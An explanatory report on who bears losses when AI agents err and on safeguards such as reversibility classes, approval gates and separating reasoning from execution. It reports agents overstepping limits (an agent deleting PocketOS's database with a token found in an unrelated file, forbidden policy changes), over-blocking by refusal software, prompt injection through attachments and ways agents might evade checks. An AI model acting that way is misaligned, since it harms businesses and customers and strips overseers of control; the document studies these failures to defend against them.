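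A bank's terms also cannot remove consumers' statutory rights because, as the CFPB notes, the Act invalidates any agreement that waives them. This matters most for Citi, whose November terms make customers responsible even if someone hacks their agent, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. If a thief steals a consumer's password from the agent's provider, holding the consumer responsible would probably conflict with the CFPB's position on hacked companies.

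Realtid's *Bankerna* reports that Wells Fargo also expects customers to keep proof that they withdrew an agent's authority. Elaine Duffus, a consultant quoted there, asks what happens if the agent keeps acting after the customer tells it to stop. Under Regulation E, the customer remains liable unless they also told the bank.

The banks have acted mainly on anticipated harm. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* found that the October reports did not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. Banks also have a commercial motive, because agents could move customers' savings to accounts that pay more interest. One estimate in the National Law Review puts the cost to banks at $47 billion a year. Regulators have indicated that the law may need clarifying, and lawyers interviewed for Hill's (2026) *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect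 litigation.

### Suppliers and outsiders

A customer who cannot recover money from the bank may try to claim it from the agent's provider, but the law on such claims is much less settled. The Mondaq alert gives the hypothetical example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every instruction but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The customer could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. The outcome would depend on what the customer asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive.

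The contract between a firm and its supplier usually determines who bears a loss, and software contracts commonly cap what the supplier must pay. Insurance can cover some of the remaining loss. PYMNTS describes a product launched at Lloyd's of London in May 2025 that covers claims against a business by customers or third parties harmed when its AI underperforms. As described, it would not reimburse a shop for refunds its own agent overpaid.

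Outsiders have no contract to rely on. In the EU, some will be able to claim against manufacturers under the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive counts software as a product, and claimants must show that it was defective but not that the manufacturer was careless. It covers the destruction or corruption of data only for individuals who do not use the data for professional purposes. If an agent wiped someone's family photographs, the owner could have a claim unless they could restore the photographs from a backup at no cost. PocketOS could not have claimed for its booking database, even in the EU. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, such as those from a bad trade or a mistaken refund.

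The EU AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but it does not set out who must compensate whom. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or has a use on the Act's list. Issuing refunds, restarting services, trading or deploying code does not by itself make an agent high-risk, but the agent's purpose could. A payment agent would probably qualify if a public authority used it to grant or reclaim welfare benefits, and a restart agent might if it were a safety component in running an electricity supply. The list's main financial entries cover credit checks and the pricing of life and health insurance, so an ordinary trading agent falls outside it, though financial regulators have their own rules for automated trading. Deploying code is not on the list either, even if the deployed software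 has a listed use.

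## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

An action usually causes smaller losses when someone can undo it. A shop that cancels a mistaken refund before the money leaves doesn't have to recover it from the customer. Many proposed safeguards therefore depend on how easily someone can undo an action, and apply to classes of action rather than to an agent as a whole.

One agent usually takes several kinds of action. While handling a complaint, a refund agent might look up an order, add a note to it, pay £40 and email the customer. If the shop applied one rule to all of these, either staff would have to approve every lookup or payments would go through unchecked. Sorting actions into classes lets lookups run freely while payments wait for approval. An action class is a group of tool calls that have the same kind of effect and can be undone in the same way. Hsu and colleagues add that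 institutions already control access by type of action, so an examiner can compare an agent's permitted and prohibited classes with its actual permissions.

Actions by the same tool can belong to different classes. A tool that runs database queries can read one row or delete a whole table, depending on the query. Sorting calls one at a time can also miss what several agents do together. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, a second prepares a transaction and a third submits it, and none of them could have done all three steps alone.

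### Restoration, compensation and irreversibility

Restoration puts the earlier state back exactly, as when an engineer recovers a deleted file from a complete copy. Compensation is a second action that makes up for the first without erasing it. If a shop charges a customer twice, it can refund the second charge, but the customer was without that money in the meantime and the statement shows both transactions. An action is irreversible if neither remedy exists. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if compensation would cost too much to be practical. These ideas come from database research on long transactions, which a system often cannot cancel halfway through.

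Compensation does not always work. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel simultaneously. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight. In another example, a company withdraws an offer after a supplier has already acted on it.

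Compensating for an action can also be a mistake. Suppose an agent charges a customer, receives no reply because the connection drops, and issues a refund to be safe. If the charge never went through, the shop has given money away. Trofimov and Novikov argue that the software must establish whether the first action happened before compensating for it, which is possible only if the payment system offers a way to check.

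### Five classes, from R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Act freely | Look up order 118 |
| R1: restorable | Putting the earlier state back exactly | Act, then notify someone | Edit a private settings file after saving a copy |
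| R2: compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance | Buy a few shares in a heavily traded company |
| R3: hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access or availability | Ask every time | Restart a live service |
| R4: irreversible | Nothing would work | Never act alone | Email a customer |

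Exact restoration, and so R1, has three conditions:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. Whoever is acting can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The PocketOS deletion met the first condition because Railway held a separate backup, but failed the second because only Railway could use that backup. The deletion was therefore R3 for PocketOS, even though it eventually got all the data back.

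Because of the third condition, nobody can undo a disclosure. Deleting a message does not make its readers forget it, so Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, and organisations using their scheme cannot lower that class. They make an exception for incidental notifications. If a refund triggers an automatic email from the payment company, the class depends on the refund alone, but if the agent itself writes to the customer, the email is R4. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

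When a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class, and an unrecognised call counts as R4. A tool starts in the class of its broadest effect, and narrower rules can lower the class for particular inputs. These rules need care because a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, can still call a function that changes something. An organisation can also lower a class by making an action easier to undo, for example by saving a copy of a private file before every edit. If the copy fails, the original class applies again.

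### Twelve classes of action

Hsu and colleagues sort actions by what the agent does, from reading to delegating work to other agents. The last column of this table shows roughly where their examples would fall under Waghmare and Sufi's criteria.

| Class | Examples | Reversibility, per Hsu and colleagues | Approximate R class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: read | Search a policy, query transactions | Not applicable | R0 |
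| A2: analyse | Score or simulate in memory | Not applicable | R0 |
| A3: draft for a person | Emails, code, memos | Fully reversible | R0–R1 |
| A4: recommend or route | Escalate a case | Fully reversible | R0–R1 |
| A5: write internally | Add a case note, open a pull request | Reversible | R1–R2 |
| A6: commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Semi-reversible | R1–R2 |
| A7: communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse | R4 |
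| A8: make a bounded transaction | Block a card, trade within a cancellation window | Partially reversible | R2–R3 |
| A9: move funds | Release a wire transfer, settle a payment | Irreversible | R2–R4 |
| A10: file with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect | R4 |
| A11: change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy to production | Irreversible and risk-amplifying | R2–R4 |
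| A12: delegate | Create sub-agents, grant credentials | Amplifying | R3 for credentials; otherwise no clear equivalent |

The schemes mostly agree about reading, drafting and regulatory filings. They disagree about messages to outsiders, which Hsu and colleagues call hard to reverse and Waghmare and Sufi call irreversible. "Irreversible" seems right if the question is only whether someone can take the message back, though a correction can limit the damage.

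Hsu and colleagues are stricter about money and deployments. They call all movements of funds irreversible, although a company can reverse a transfer between two of its own accounts. They also call deploying to production irreversible, although programmers routinely return to the previous version of their code. Their grades reflect an action's consequences as well as its reversibility, which explains much of the difference. The grade "amplifying", for example, describes an action that leads to others. A person can stop a sub-agent in a second, but that does not undo what it has already done.

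The twelve classes are probably more useful for granting permissions than for planning recovery. They resemble the permissions organisations already manage, but a single class such as A11 contains both routine code changes and permanent data loss.

### The registry and MCP's own labels

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, placing 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. R4 therefore contains 21% of all the tools and more than half of those that change anything. The ratings are drafts prepared with AI assistance, and each reflects the broadest thing a tool can do. An agent might use an R4 database tool mostly for harmless queries, so the ratings do not show that 21% of agents' actions are irreversible.

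MCP has its own labels, with which developers can describe their tools. According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, there are four yes-or-no hints about behaviour:

- whether the tool only reads
- whether its changes are destructive
- whether repeating a call is safe
- whether it deals with outside systems

If a developer leaves out a hint, the cautious default applies, so a tool with no labels counts as potentially destructive. According to the post, a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, and labels are no substitute for enforced controls.

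To compare these labels with their own ratings, Waghmare and Sufi converted the labels to the same scale. Read-only tools became R0, and all other tools that deal with outside systems became R4. Of the rest, destructive tools became R3 and the others R1. The converted labels differed from the registry for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, about a quarter. The labels were higher for 85 tools and lower for 33, including ten tools rated R4 in the registry but labelled read-only. If an organisation required approval for tools rated R2 or above, using the labels instead of the registry would change the decision for 61 tools, 20 of which would no longer need approval.

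Most of the matches come from tools that only read, which makes the overall agreement look better than it is. Among the 178 comparable tools that the registry treats as changing something, the registry's class and the class converted from the MCP labels matched for fewer than half (83). The conversion itself causes some of the mismatches, so they don't show that developers mislabelled the other tools. No combination of labels converts to R2, because MCP has no label for compensation. The conversion also rates every change to an outside system as R4, however easy it is to correct, which raised 32 of the 39 comparable R3 tools to R4.

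Many tools also lack useful labels. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on publicly reachable MCP servers and found that only 12.9% had a destructive or non-destructive label that applied. Many others had such a label, but it didn't apply because the tool was also labelled read-only. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), a project blog post, mentions a proposal to add a label for whether a tool's effects can be undone, but a yes-or-no label would still not distinguish restoration from compensation.

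### Whether people classify consistently

Waghmare and Sufi also reviewed a sample of 150 registry tools. Sufi rated 148 and left two undecided for lack of information. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. Agreement varied greatly by class:

| Registry class | Tools rated in the review | Matching ratings |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
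| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The overall match of 51% depends partly on the sample, which included every R1 and R2 tool in the registry. If the sample had matched the registry's mix of classes, the same match rates for each class would have given an overall match of about 74%. Neither figure shows the near-total disagreement over R1.

Neither figure measures how consistently people classify, which would require at least two people to rate the same tools independently. Here a coauthor reviewed the project's own draft, and Sufi approved AI suggestions in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. The authors had proposed an experiment with three people but did not carry it out. The differences that arose in the review suggest that people might disagree about whether outsiders would see a change, who could perform the recovery, and whether to count possible failures. Tool descriptions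 often leave out the circumstances these questions depend on, so reading them more carefully might not settle the disagreements.

There is slightly better evidence on the simpler question of whether a tool is destructive. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, had AI models judge this, then asked two people to label 60 of the same tools without seeing the models' answers. The people were sure about 56, and their agreed label matched the models' for 51 of those. In the other five cases, the models called an action destructive, such as renaming a project, but the people considered it reversible or harmless. However, the two people settled each label by discussion, and the paper does not report how often they agreed beforehand. Hsu and colleagues also list consistency between reviewers as an open question for their twelve classes.

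It is therefore plausible that people can reliably recognise the extremes, but nobody has shown that they can separate R1, R2 and R3. Until someone does, an organisation would be wise to record why it chose a class, including who would undo the action and how, so that others can check the reasoning.

### Reversibility and severity

Whether an action can be undone is separate from its severity, or how much harm it does. An email that gives one customer the wrong delivery day is irreversible but usually trivial. A faulty deployment that stops a shop from taking payments may take minutes to reverse, but the shop loses sales until someone notices. Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes do not replace an assessment of severity.

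Their suggested policies nevertheless depend on reversibility alone. If a shop followed them literally, its agent could never email a customer without involving a person, however routine the message. Such rules can also make agents perform worse. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested software that refused any change an agent proposed unless it could find a good enough way to undo it. In simulated customer service, the software improved average task scores in only eight of 18 combinations of model and type of work. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, but five of the six did worse on retail tasks, and the strongest retail model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Retail scores may have fallen because customers sometimes ask for changes that cannot be undone. The scores do not measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

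Other schemes are based on more than reversibility. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades harmful actions from L0 to L6 by whether they can be undone, whether they affect other people, and whether they give anyone new access. Irreversibly deleting the user's own file is L3, while an action that affects someone else is at least L4, even if it can be undone. The scale doesn't account for amounts, so a £4 payment and a £4,000 payment to the same stranger would get the same grade.

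Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend sorting actions by both reversibility and impact. They warn that categories that are too broad block safe actions, while categories that are too fine become a burden to maintain. A simple version for the four agents might look like this:

| | Little harm if wrong | Serious harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
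| **Someone can restore or compensate (R1–R2)** | Adding a wrong note to an order: let the agent act and check samples | Deploying faulty payment code: watch closely and be ready to reverse it |
| **Recovery is hard or impossible (R3–R4)** | Emailing the wrong delivery day: allow routine messages and restrict their content | Sending the trading account's balance to a stranger: block it or require approval |

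An action's size can change which column it belongs in. Mistaken refunds of £5 and £5,000 may be equally hard to recover, but only the larger one is likely to worry the shop.

### Hard cases

Whether an action can be undone can change over time. Kang and colleagues have a category for actions that are reversible only while some condition holds, and software checks that condition against the current state. Agents that issue refunds, restart services, trade or deploy code all take actions of this kind.

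Suppose the refund agent pays £40 to the wrong customer. The payment company may let the shop cancel the refund until settlement, when the transfer becomes final. Cancelling restores the money, so the refund is R1, although a strict reading of the third condition might make it R2 if the customer has already seen a notification. After settlement, the shop needs the customer's cooperation or a legal claim, which makes the refund R3, or R4 if the customer has disappeared. Under the twelve classes, settlement moves the refund from roughly A8 to A9. The shop should assume the post-settlement class unless its software can confirm that the refund is still cancellable.

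A restart clears the server's memory, and no reverse action restores it. If the service keeps sessions in a separate database, users may notice only a short pause. If it keeps them in memory, users could lose half-finished forms, and a payment in progress could be left in an unknown state. Waghmare and Sufi put all changes to availability in R3, which seems too strict for a service that keeps sessions in a database. Its owner could reasonably document an exception and treat the restart as R2. R3 is appropriate for a service that keeps sessions in memory, and any unsaved work that nobody can reconstruct is R4. Hsu and colleagues do not list restarts, but A11 is the closest fit.

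The trading agent can cancel an unfilled order. Once an order is filled, an offsetting trade can return the owner to roughly the same holdings, but the original trade stays on the record. If the agent mistakenly buys 1,000 shares at £10 and immediately sells them at £9.98, the mistake costs £20 plus fees. If nobody notices until the price has fallen to £9, it costs £1,000 plus fees. A filled trade is therefore R2 only if the owner can limit the loss in advance, which requires a modest position, a busy market and quick detection. R3 would be a safer classification for a large holding in a token like Lobstar, where a single sale can push the price down.

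The deployment agent might release new code that deletes a database column containing customers' delivery instructions. Redeploying the old code would not bring the instructions back, and the old code might fail without them. Restoring yesterday's backup would recover them but erase today's orders. The same conflict appeared in the recovery experiments by Waghmare and Sufi. Since the worst effect determines the class, the release is R3 if engineers can combine the backup with the new orders by hand, and R4 if there is no backup. The team could reduce the risk by splitting the release in two. The agent would first deploy code that ignores the column, a change that is easy to reverse. Weeks later, the team would delete the column as a separate action with its own approval.

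## Why the safeguards must sit outside the model

Sorting actions by reversibility shows where an agent most needs safeguards. It does not explain why those safeguards can't simply be instructions to the model. The case for putting them elsewhere has four premises:

1. Agents make mistakes at some rate.
2. They act faster and more often than people can watch.
3. Nobody can undo some of the effects.
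4. Instructions in a prompt influence a model without binding it.

Each premise rules out a simpler arrangement. If agents never made mistakes, a shop would need no safeguards. If they were slow, an employee could watch and step in. If every effect were reversible, the shop could correct mistakes afterwards, and if instructions were binding, it could simply write its refund policy into the prompt. When all four premises hold, something other than the model has to check and limit its actions, watch their effects and repair the damage. That could be the harness, the payment system, other software or a person. How strict the safeguards should be depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

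### How small error rates add up

Suppose each action has a probability *p* of a serious error, and errors are independent of each other. The chance of at least one error in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of making a serious error on each action, its chance of making at least one in 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An agent that pays 50 refunds a day reaches 1,000 actions in 20 days. After 5,000 actions, the chance is over 99%. To keep the chance down to 5% over 1,000 actions, the agent could average only about one serious error per 19,500 actions.

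Errors often share a cause, so they are not independent. If the shop's agent reads an outdated returns policy, it may get every late return wrong until someone updates the page. Suppose errors come in runs of 50, with the same average of one per 1,000 actions. A run then starts once in 50,000 actions, so the chance of any error in 1,000 actions falls to about 2%. But each run produces 50 wrong refunds, and at £40 each the shop loses £2,000. The expected loss is the same as with independent errors, but the shop has to prepare for rarer and larger losses.

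Correlated errors also make a successful trial less reassuring. An agent with this error rate would get through 1,000 refunds without a mistake 37% of the time if errors were independent, but 98% if they came in runs of 50.

### Average success and succeeding every time

Few figures on deployed agents are public, so most evidence for the first premise comes from benchmarks, which test agents on simulated tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or changing a booking, with 20 attempts at each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average success rate of 66.5%, but it succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of the tasks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) reports similar averages, between 64% and 84%, for 16 systems working on customer records.

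Claude Opus 5 could do nearly half the tasks dependably, and its failures were concentrated in the rest. If it had instead had an independent 66.5% chance on every attempt at every task, it would have succeeded 20 times out of 20 on only about 0.03% of tasks, and the gap between its two figures would have been much wider. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B was far more erratic. It succeeded at least once on 89% of tasks but every time on only 11%, so on most tasks the result varied from one attempt to the next.

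A shop handles each refund once, so the number of mistakes it should expect depends on the agent's average success rate. But the shop can tell in advance which requests to leave to the agent only if the agent consistently succeeds on the same kinds of request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks is much easier to manage than one with a 60% chance on every task. The shop could give the first agent the tasks it can do and send the rest to clerks.

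One measure of an agent's consistency is the average of (2*p̂* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p̂* is its success rate on each task. An agent that approves the same refund in three attempts out of five scores 0.04 on that task. One that always gives the same answer scores 1, even if the answer is always wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable overall. Most models handled tool failures well, but rewording a request without changing its meaning could still change the outcome. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, though severe violations were rare.

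Kahn (2026) covered this study, by Princeton researchers including Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, for Fortune in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*. Kahn reported that reliability had improved at half the rate of accuracy on general tasks and one-seventh the rate on customer service. Those ratios come from an earlier draft. The published version includes newer models and shows moderate gains on customer service and hardly any on general tasks.

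More recent models are still unreliable. In November 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest on ShellBench, a test of personal errands, but it passed all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Across all the models tested, 15.7% of attempts broke at least one safety requirement.

### Results on τ²-bench

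The best-known test of whether agents follow a company's policy is τ²-bench (tau-squared-bench), from Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. The agent gets a written policy and a set of tools, then serves a simulated customer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half the tasks in the original version. By May 2026, the best scores on τ²-bench were 99.3% for telecoms, 91.9% for retail and 76.5% for airlines, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, *Tau2 Retail* and *Tau2 Airline* pages.

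These scores show real progress, but on tasks where the agent is given the policy. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* describes a successor, released in March 2026, that corrects faulty tasks and adds a simulated bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of the banking tasks at the first attempt and succeeded in all four attempts on 20.6%. The best figures at launch were 25.5% and 9.3%.

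An agent can also break the policy and still leave a correct final record. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites research on the airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the changes agents made broke the policy even though the final records were right. For example, an agent might cancel an eligible customer's booking without first checking eligibility.

These failure rates show that agents still make mistakes on ordinary business tasks, which is all the first premise requires. They can't be used as *p* in the formula above, because a failed task may only mean that a customer didn't get a refund they were owed, which is annoying but easy to fix.

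### Instructions and enforcement

A shop can tell its agent never to refund more than £100, or it can have its payment software reject any refund above £100. The instruction makes a large refund less likely, but the software blocks it even if the agent ignores the instruction and requests one.

Fokou (2026) argues in *PARALLAX* that instructions are a weak defence because a model processes them the same way as everything else it reads, including customers' messages and attachments. It cannot reliably tell its owner's rules from text that looks like a rule, so hidden text in an attachment can lead it to break the shop's policy.

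Careful instructions are not always enough, even for a well-trained model. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had written instructions to be careful. Fokou's own tests give some support to relying on the model, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmful request in a range of attacks, with or without safety instructions in the prompt. But refusing an obvious attack is easier than applying a policy correctly to a polite customer. Im recorded every database change that agents made in 2,160 τ²-bench conversations. In 11.1% of the conversations without extra checks, agents made a forbidden change despite having the policy in writing. The rate was 19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the retailer, so instructions can work well, but a company would have to measure its own agent to know whether they do.

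Instructions are still necessary because software can enforce only what it can check. It can easily compare a refund with a cap or the price of the order, but it can't easily determine whether a photograph shows a cracked kettle, so the model or a person has to judge that.

### Separating reasoning from execution

Fokou argues that the part of a system that reasons about actions must be unable to execute them, which is a stricter position than most. In one sense every agent already works this way, because the harness runs the model's tool calls, but many harnesses run almost anything the model requests. An agent that can run arbitrary commands may be able to find other credentials or edit the files that contain its restrictions.

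Parallax, the design Fokou published in April 2026, confines the agent to a process with no access to files or tools. All it can do is send proposed actions to a separate process, the engine, which checks them in up to four stages:

1. Fixed rules allow or block an action according to its type and target.
2. Pattern-matching rules and a small classifier search for signs of an attack.
3. A different language model judges the action without seeing the conversation, so nothing said there can mislead it.
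4. A person decides, and the engine blocks the action if nobody answers.

Fixed rules settle most actions immediately. If a check crashes, the engine blocks the action. The engine also saves a copy of any file before changing or deleting it.

To test the engine, Fokou sent it 280 harmful tool calls directly, as if an attacker already controlled the model. With the default settings, the engine blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate actions. With the strictest settings, it blocked all 280, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. These results probably overstate how well the engine works, because Fokou added rules after testing revealed gaps, and the final figures appear to come from the same set of attacks.

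The design has other drawbacks. The classifier and the second language model each took about two seconds per action, which hardly matters for a refund but would rule out fast trading. Fokou expects to make the classifier much faster. The engine is also a single point of failure, because anyone who compromises it defeats the whole design. Restoring its saved copies cannot undo an email or a payment that has already been sent.

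Separation guarantees that a check takes place, but the check can still miss mistakes. If the rules allow refunds of up to £100, a mistaken £40 refund goes through. Sending it to the second model might not help, because that model can't see the conversation that would reveal the mistake. The design also doesn't fully follow the principle, since the engine relies on a language model for some decisions. A refund agent with two or three narrow tools could probably get most of the protection from a restricted credential and a harness it cannot modify. Full separation seems more worthwhile for restart and deployment agents that can run arbitrary commands.

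### Better models, human error and the cost of checking

Safeguards will still be needed when better models make fewer mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability remains a separate concern unless accuracy is perfect, and that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Companies are also likely to give better models more to do. If the error rate falls tenfold while the number of actions grows tenfold, the expected number of serious errors stays the same. A better model may also still act on a wrong order record if it has no information suggesting that the record is wrong. The case for relaxing safeguards as models improve is stronger for small, correctable actions. A shop that has measured one error in 100,000 refunds by its agent could sensibly raise the cap on refunds issued without approval, though it would still want a cap.

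Firms don't rely on instructions alone to control employees' mistakes. A clerk may need a manager's approval for a large refund, and programmers review each other's code before it goes live. The comparison with employees therefore supports putting safeguards outside the model. It also suggests that if samples show the agent makes fewer mistakes than the clerks, the shop has little reason to set a lower limit on each of its refunds than on each of theirs. The shop still has reason to limit the agent's total refunds, because many copies of one agent can make the same mistake at the same time, which is unlikely with many different clerks.

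Bad checks do remove the benefit of automation. Im tried three safeguards: verifying the evidence before a change, asking the agent to correct a rejected change, and stopping the conversation so a person could take over. None significantly reduced forbidden changes. In the conversations Im traced, the summary the checks relied on left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity, so the checks rejected valid requests.

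Good checks can still be fast. Parallax's fixed rules took less than a millisecond. Human review takes far longer, which is a reason to reserve it for actions where a mistake would be expensive. Without any checks, a company might not be able to automate the work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

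### Checks before, during and after an action

Safeguards can act before an action, while its effects are developing, or afterwards, and each timing leaves a different gap:

| Timing | A failure it can catch | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before | A refund of £4,000 instead of £40 | Hundreds of wrong £40 refunds that each look normal |
| During | Payments starting to fail as new code reaches more users | A database deletion that finishes in seconds |
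| After | A wrong order record that staff can correct | An email that gives one customer another's address |

Only a check beforehand can prevent an irreversible effect, but it relies on a prediction. A deployment may pass every test and still fail under real traffic. Someone has to monitor it to discover that, and monitoring depends on a visible symptom. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after valid tool calls, leaving wrong or missing records that only a later inspection would reveal.

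That inspection should cover the records as well as the conversation. In Im's study, human reviewers confirmed 11 forbidden changes. Language models that judged the conversations missed at least 10 of them, and a stronger model missed six. A simple rule that compared whether a change should have happened with whether it did caught all 11. However, the rule relied on the benchmark's answers about whether each task requires a change, which a live service doesn't have. When given the policy, the stronger model also caught all 11, but it then failed most of the correct conversations.

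An agent's repairs also need controls outside the model, because an agent that has misunderstood a situation may base the repair on the same misunderstanding. PocketOS's agent deleted the database while trying to fix a login problem.

Combining checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose one check before payment and another afterwards each miss 10% of wrong refunds. If their failures are independent, only 1% get past both. But if both rely on the same incorrect delivery date, they could miss the same refunds, and the second check would add nothing. The second check is therefore more useful if it uses a separate source, such as the courier's delivery record.

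## Approval gates and the people who approve

An approval gate holds a proposed action until a person or an independent check allows it. Its weakness is that someone has to make the right decision each time, and in recent experiments people often approved actions they should have refused.

### How a gate handles one refund

Suppose a customer has returned a faulty coffee machine from order 207, and the shop's agent wants to refund £320. The shop requires approval for refunds above £200. A well-designed gate would work as follows:

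1. The agent proposes a tool call with exact parameters: order 207, £320, to the card that paid for the order. The harness holds the call instead of running it.
2. A rule outside the model checks the parameters and denies the call, allows it or asks a person.
3. The software sends the request to someone authorised to approve refunds of that size, with evidence such as the delivery date and any earlier refunds on the order.
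4. That person approves or rejects it, and the software logs who decided and when.
5. An approval covers only that call. If the agent changes the amount or the card, it has to ask again, and an unused approval expires.
6. Immediately before paying, the software checks that the conditions still hold, for example that nobody has refunded the order in the meantime.
7. The payment system pays once, even if the harness sends the request twice.

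Huang and Zhou apply prohibitions first, then permissions for low-risk actions, and send whatever remains to a person, so an overly broad permission cannot override a prohibition. In Microsoft's SRE Agent, by contrast, administrators can add hooks, which are scripts or language models that judge individual tool calls, and a hook that allows a call overrides every other rule, including a global prohibition. The software logs each override, but a carelessly written hook could still allow an action the organisation had banned. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises against letting a language model make the final decision on risk if it reads the same untrusted content as the request, since that content could mislead it. It recommends that fixed rules decide, with a model's opinion as an optional input.

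Approvals can take days, so the software has to check conditions again before acting. A clerk may have already refunded the customer another way, or a restart that made sense when the agent proposed it might interrupt a server that has since recovered. If nobody answers, AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer and, if that fails, usually blocking the action. A refund can wait, but blocking a restart is less clearly safe because the service stays faulty. A restart agent therefore needs reviewers who are available whenever it requests approval.

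Retrying a refund can pay the customer twice. Suppose the payment system pays the £320 but the connection drops before the harness receives confirmation. If the harness tries again, the customer may get £640. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the harness attaches to the refund and reuses for every retry. A payment system that supports these keys returns the earlier result instead of paying again. The harness should create the key once, when it first records the request, because a new key for each attempt would make every retry look like a new refund. The key also shouldn't be built only from the order number and amount, or the customer could never receive a second, legitimate refund of the same size on that order. If the payment system doesn't support these keys, the harness has to look for the first payment before sending another.

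### Why the agent cannot approve its own request

An agent that reviews its own request is likely to repeat the mistake that led to it, and may also lean towards approval. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a feature of OpenAI's coding tool Codex in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that cross set boundaries. Claw Times quotes them as saying that optimising the main agent to finish tasks creates "pressure to treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle to overcome".

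Separation of duties means keeping the requester and the approver apart. In practice it requires separate credentials as well as separate roles. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in an unrelated file, and an agent that found a manager's login could approve its own refunds. In one design AWS describes, reviewers work through a separate approval application, which holds the credentials that release a paused action. In an example from Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, the agent drafts a repair but cannot carry it out until a manager with the administrator role approves.

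The principle also limits who can approve. Someone using a coding agent usually gives the instructions and approves the actions, which is reasonable when the files at risk are their own. A shop's refund agent takes its requests from customers, who benefit from approving their own refunds. Asking a customer to confirm a £320 refund in the chat could catch a wrong card number, but it couldn't protect the shop's money. An employee who asks the agent to pay a refund to their own card shouldn't approve it either.

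### Which actions need approval

AWS suggests letting agents read freely and requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes. Financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may involve several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. A reviewer can also approve a pattern of actions once, so that later matching actions go ahead without another review. AWS recommends limiting each of these approvals to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and making it revocable. Approving "all refunds" this way would in effect end the review of refunds.

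The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), first published in January by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), similarly recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. One example is a payment above a set amount. The May 2026 version also lists unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and recommends denying actions by default when no approver is reachable.

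IMDA's May version includes a worked case from Dayos, an automation software company that uses an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and changes to permissions. Barring the agent from these requests is stricter than requiring approval, and probably right where a reviewer would struggle to judge the change from a short request.

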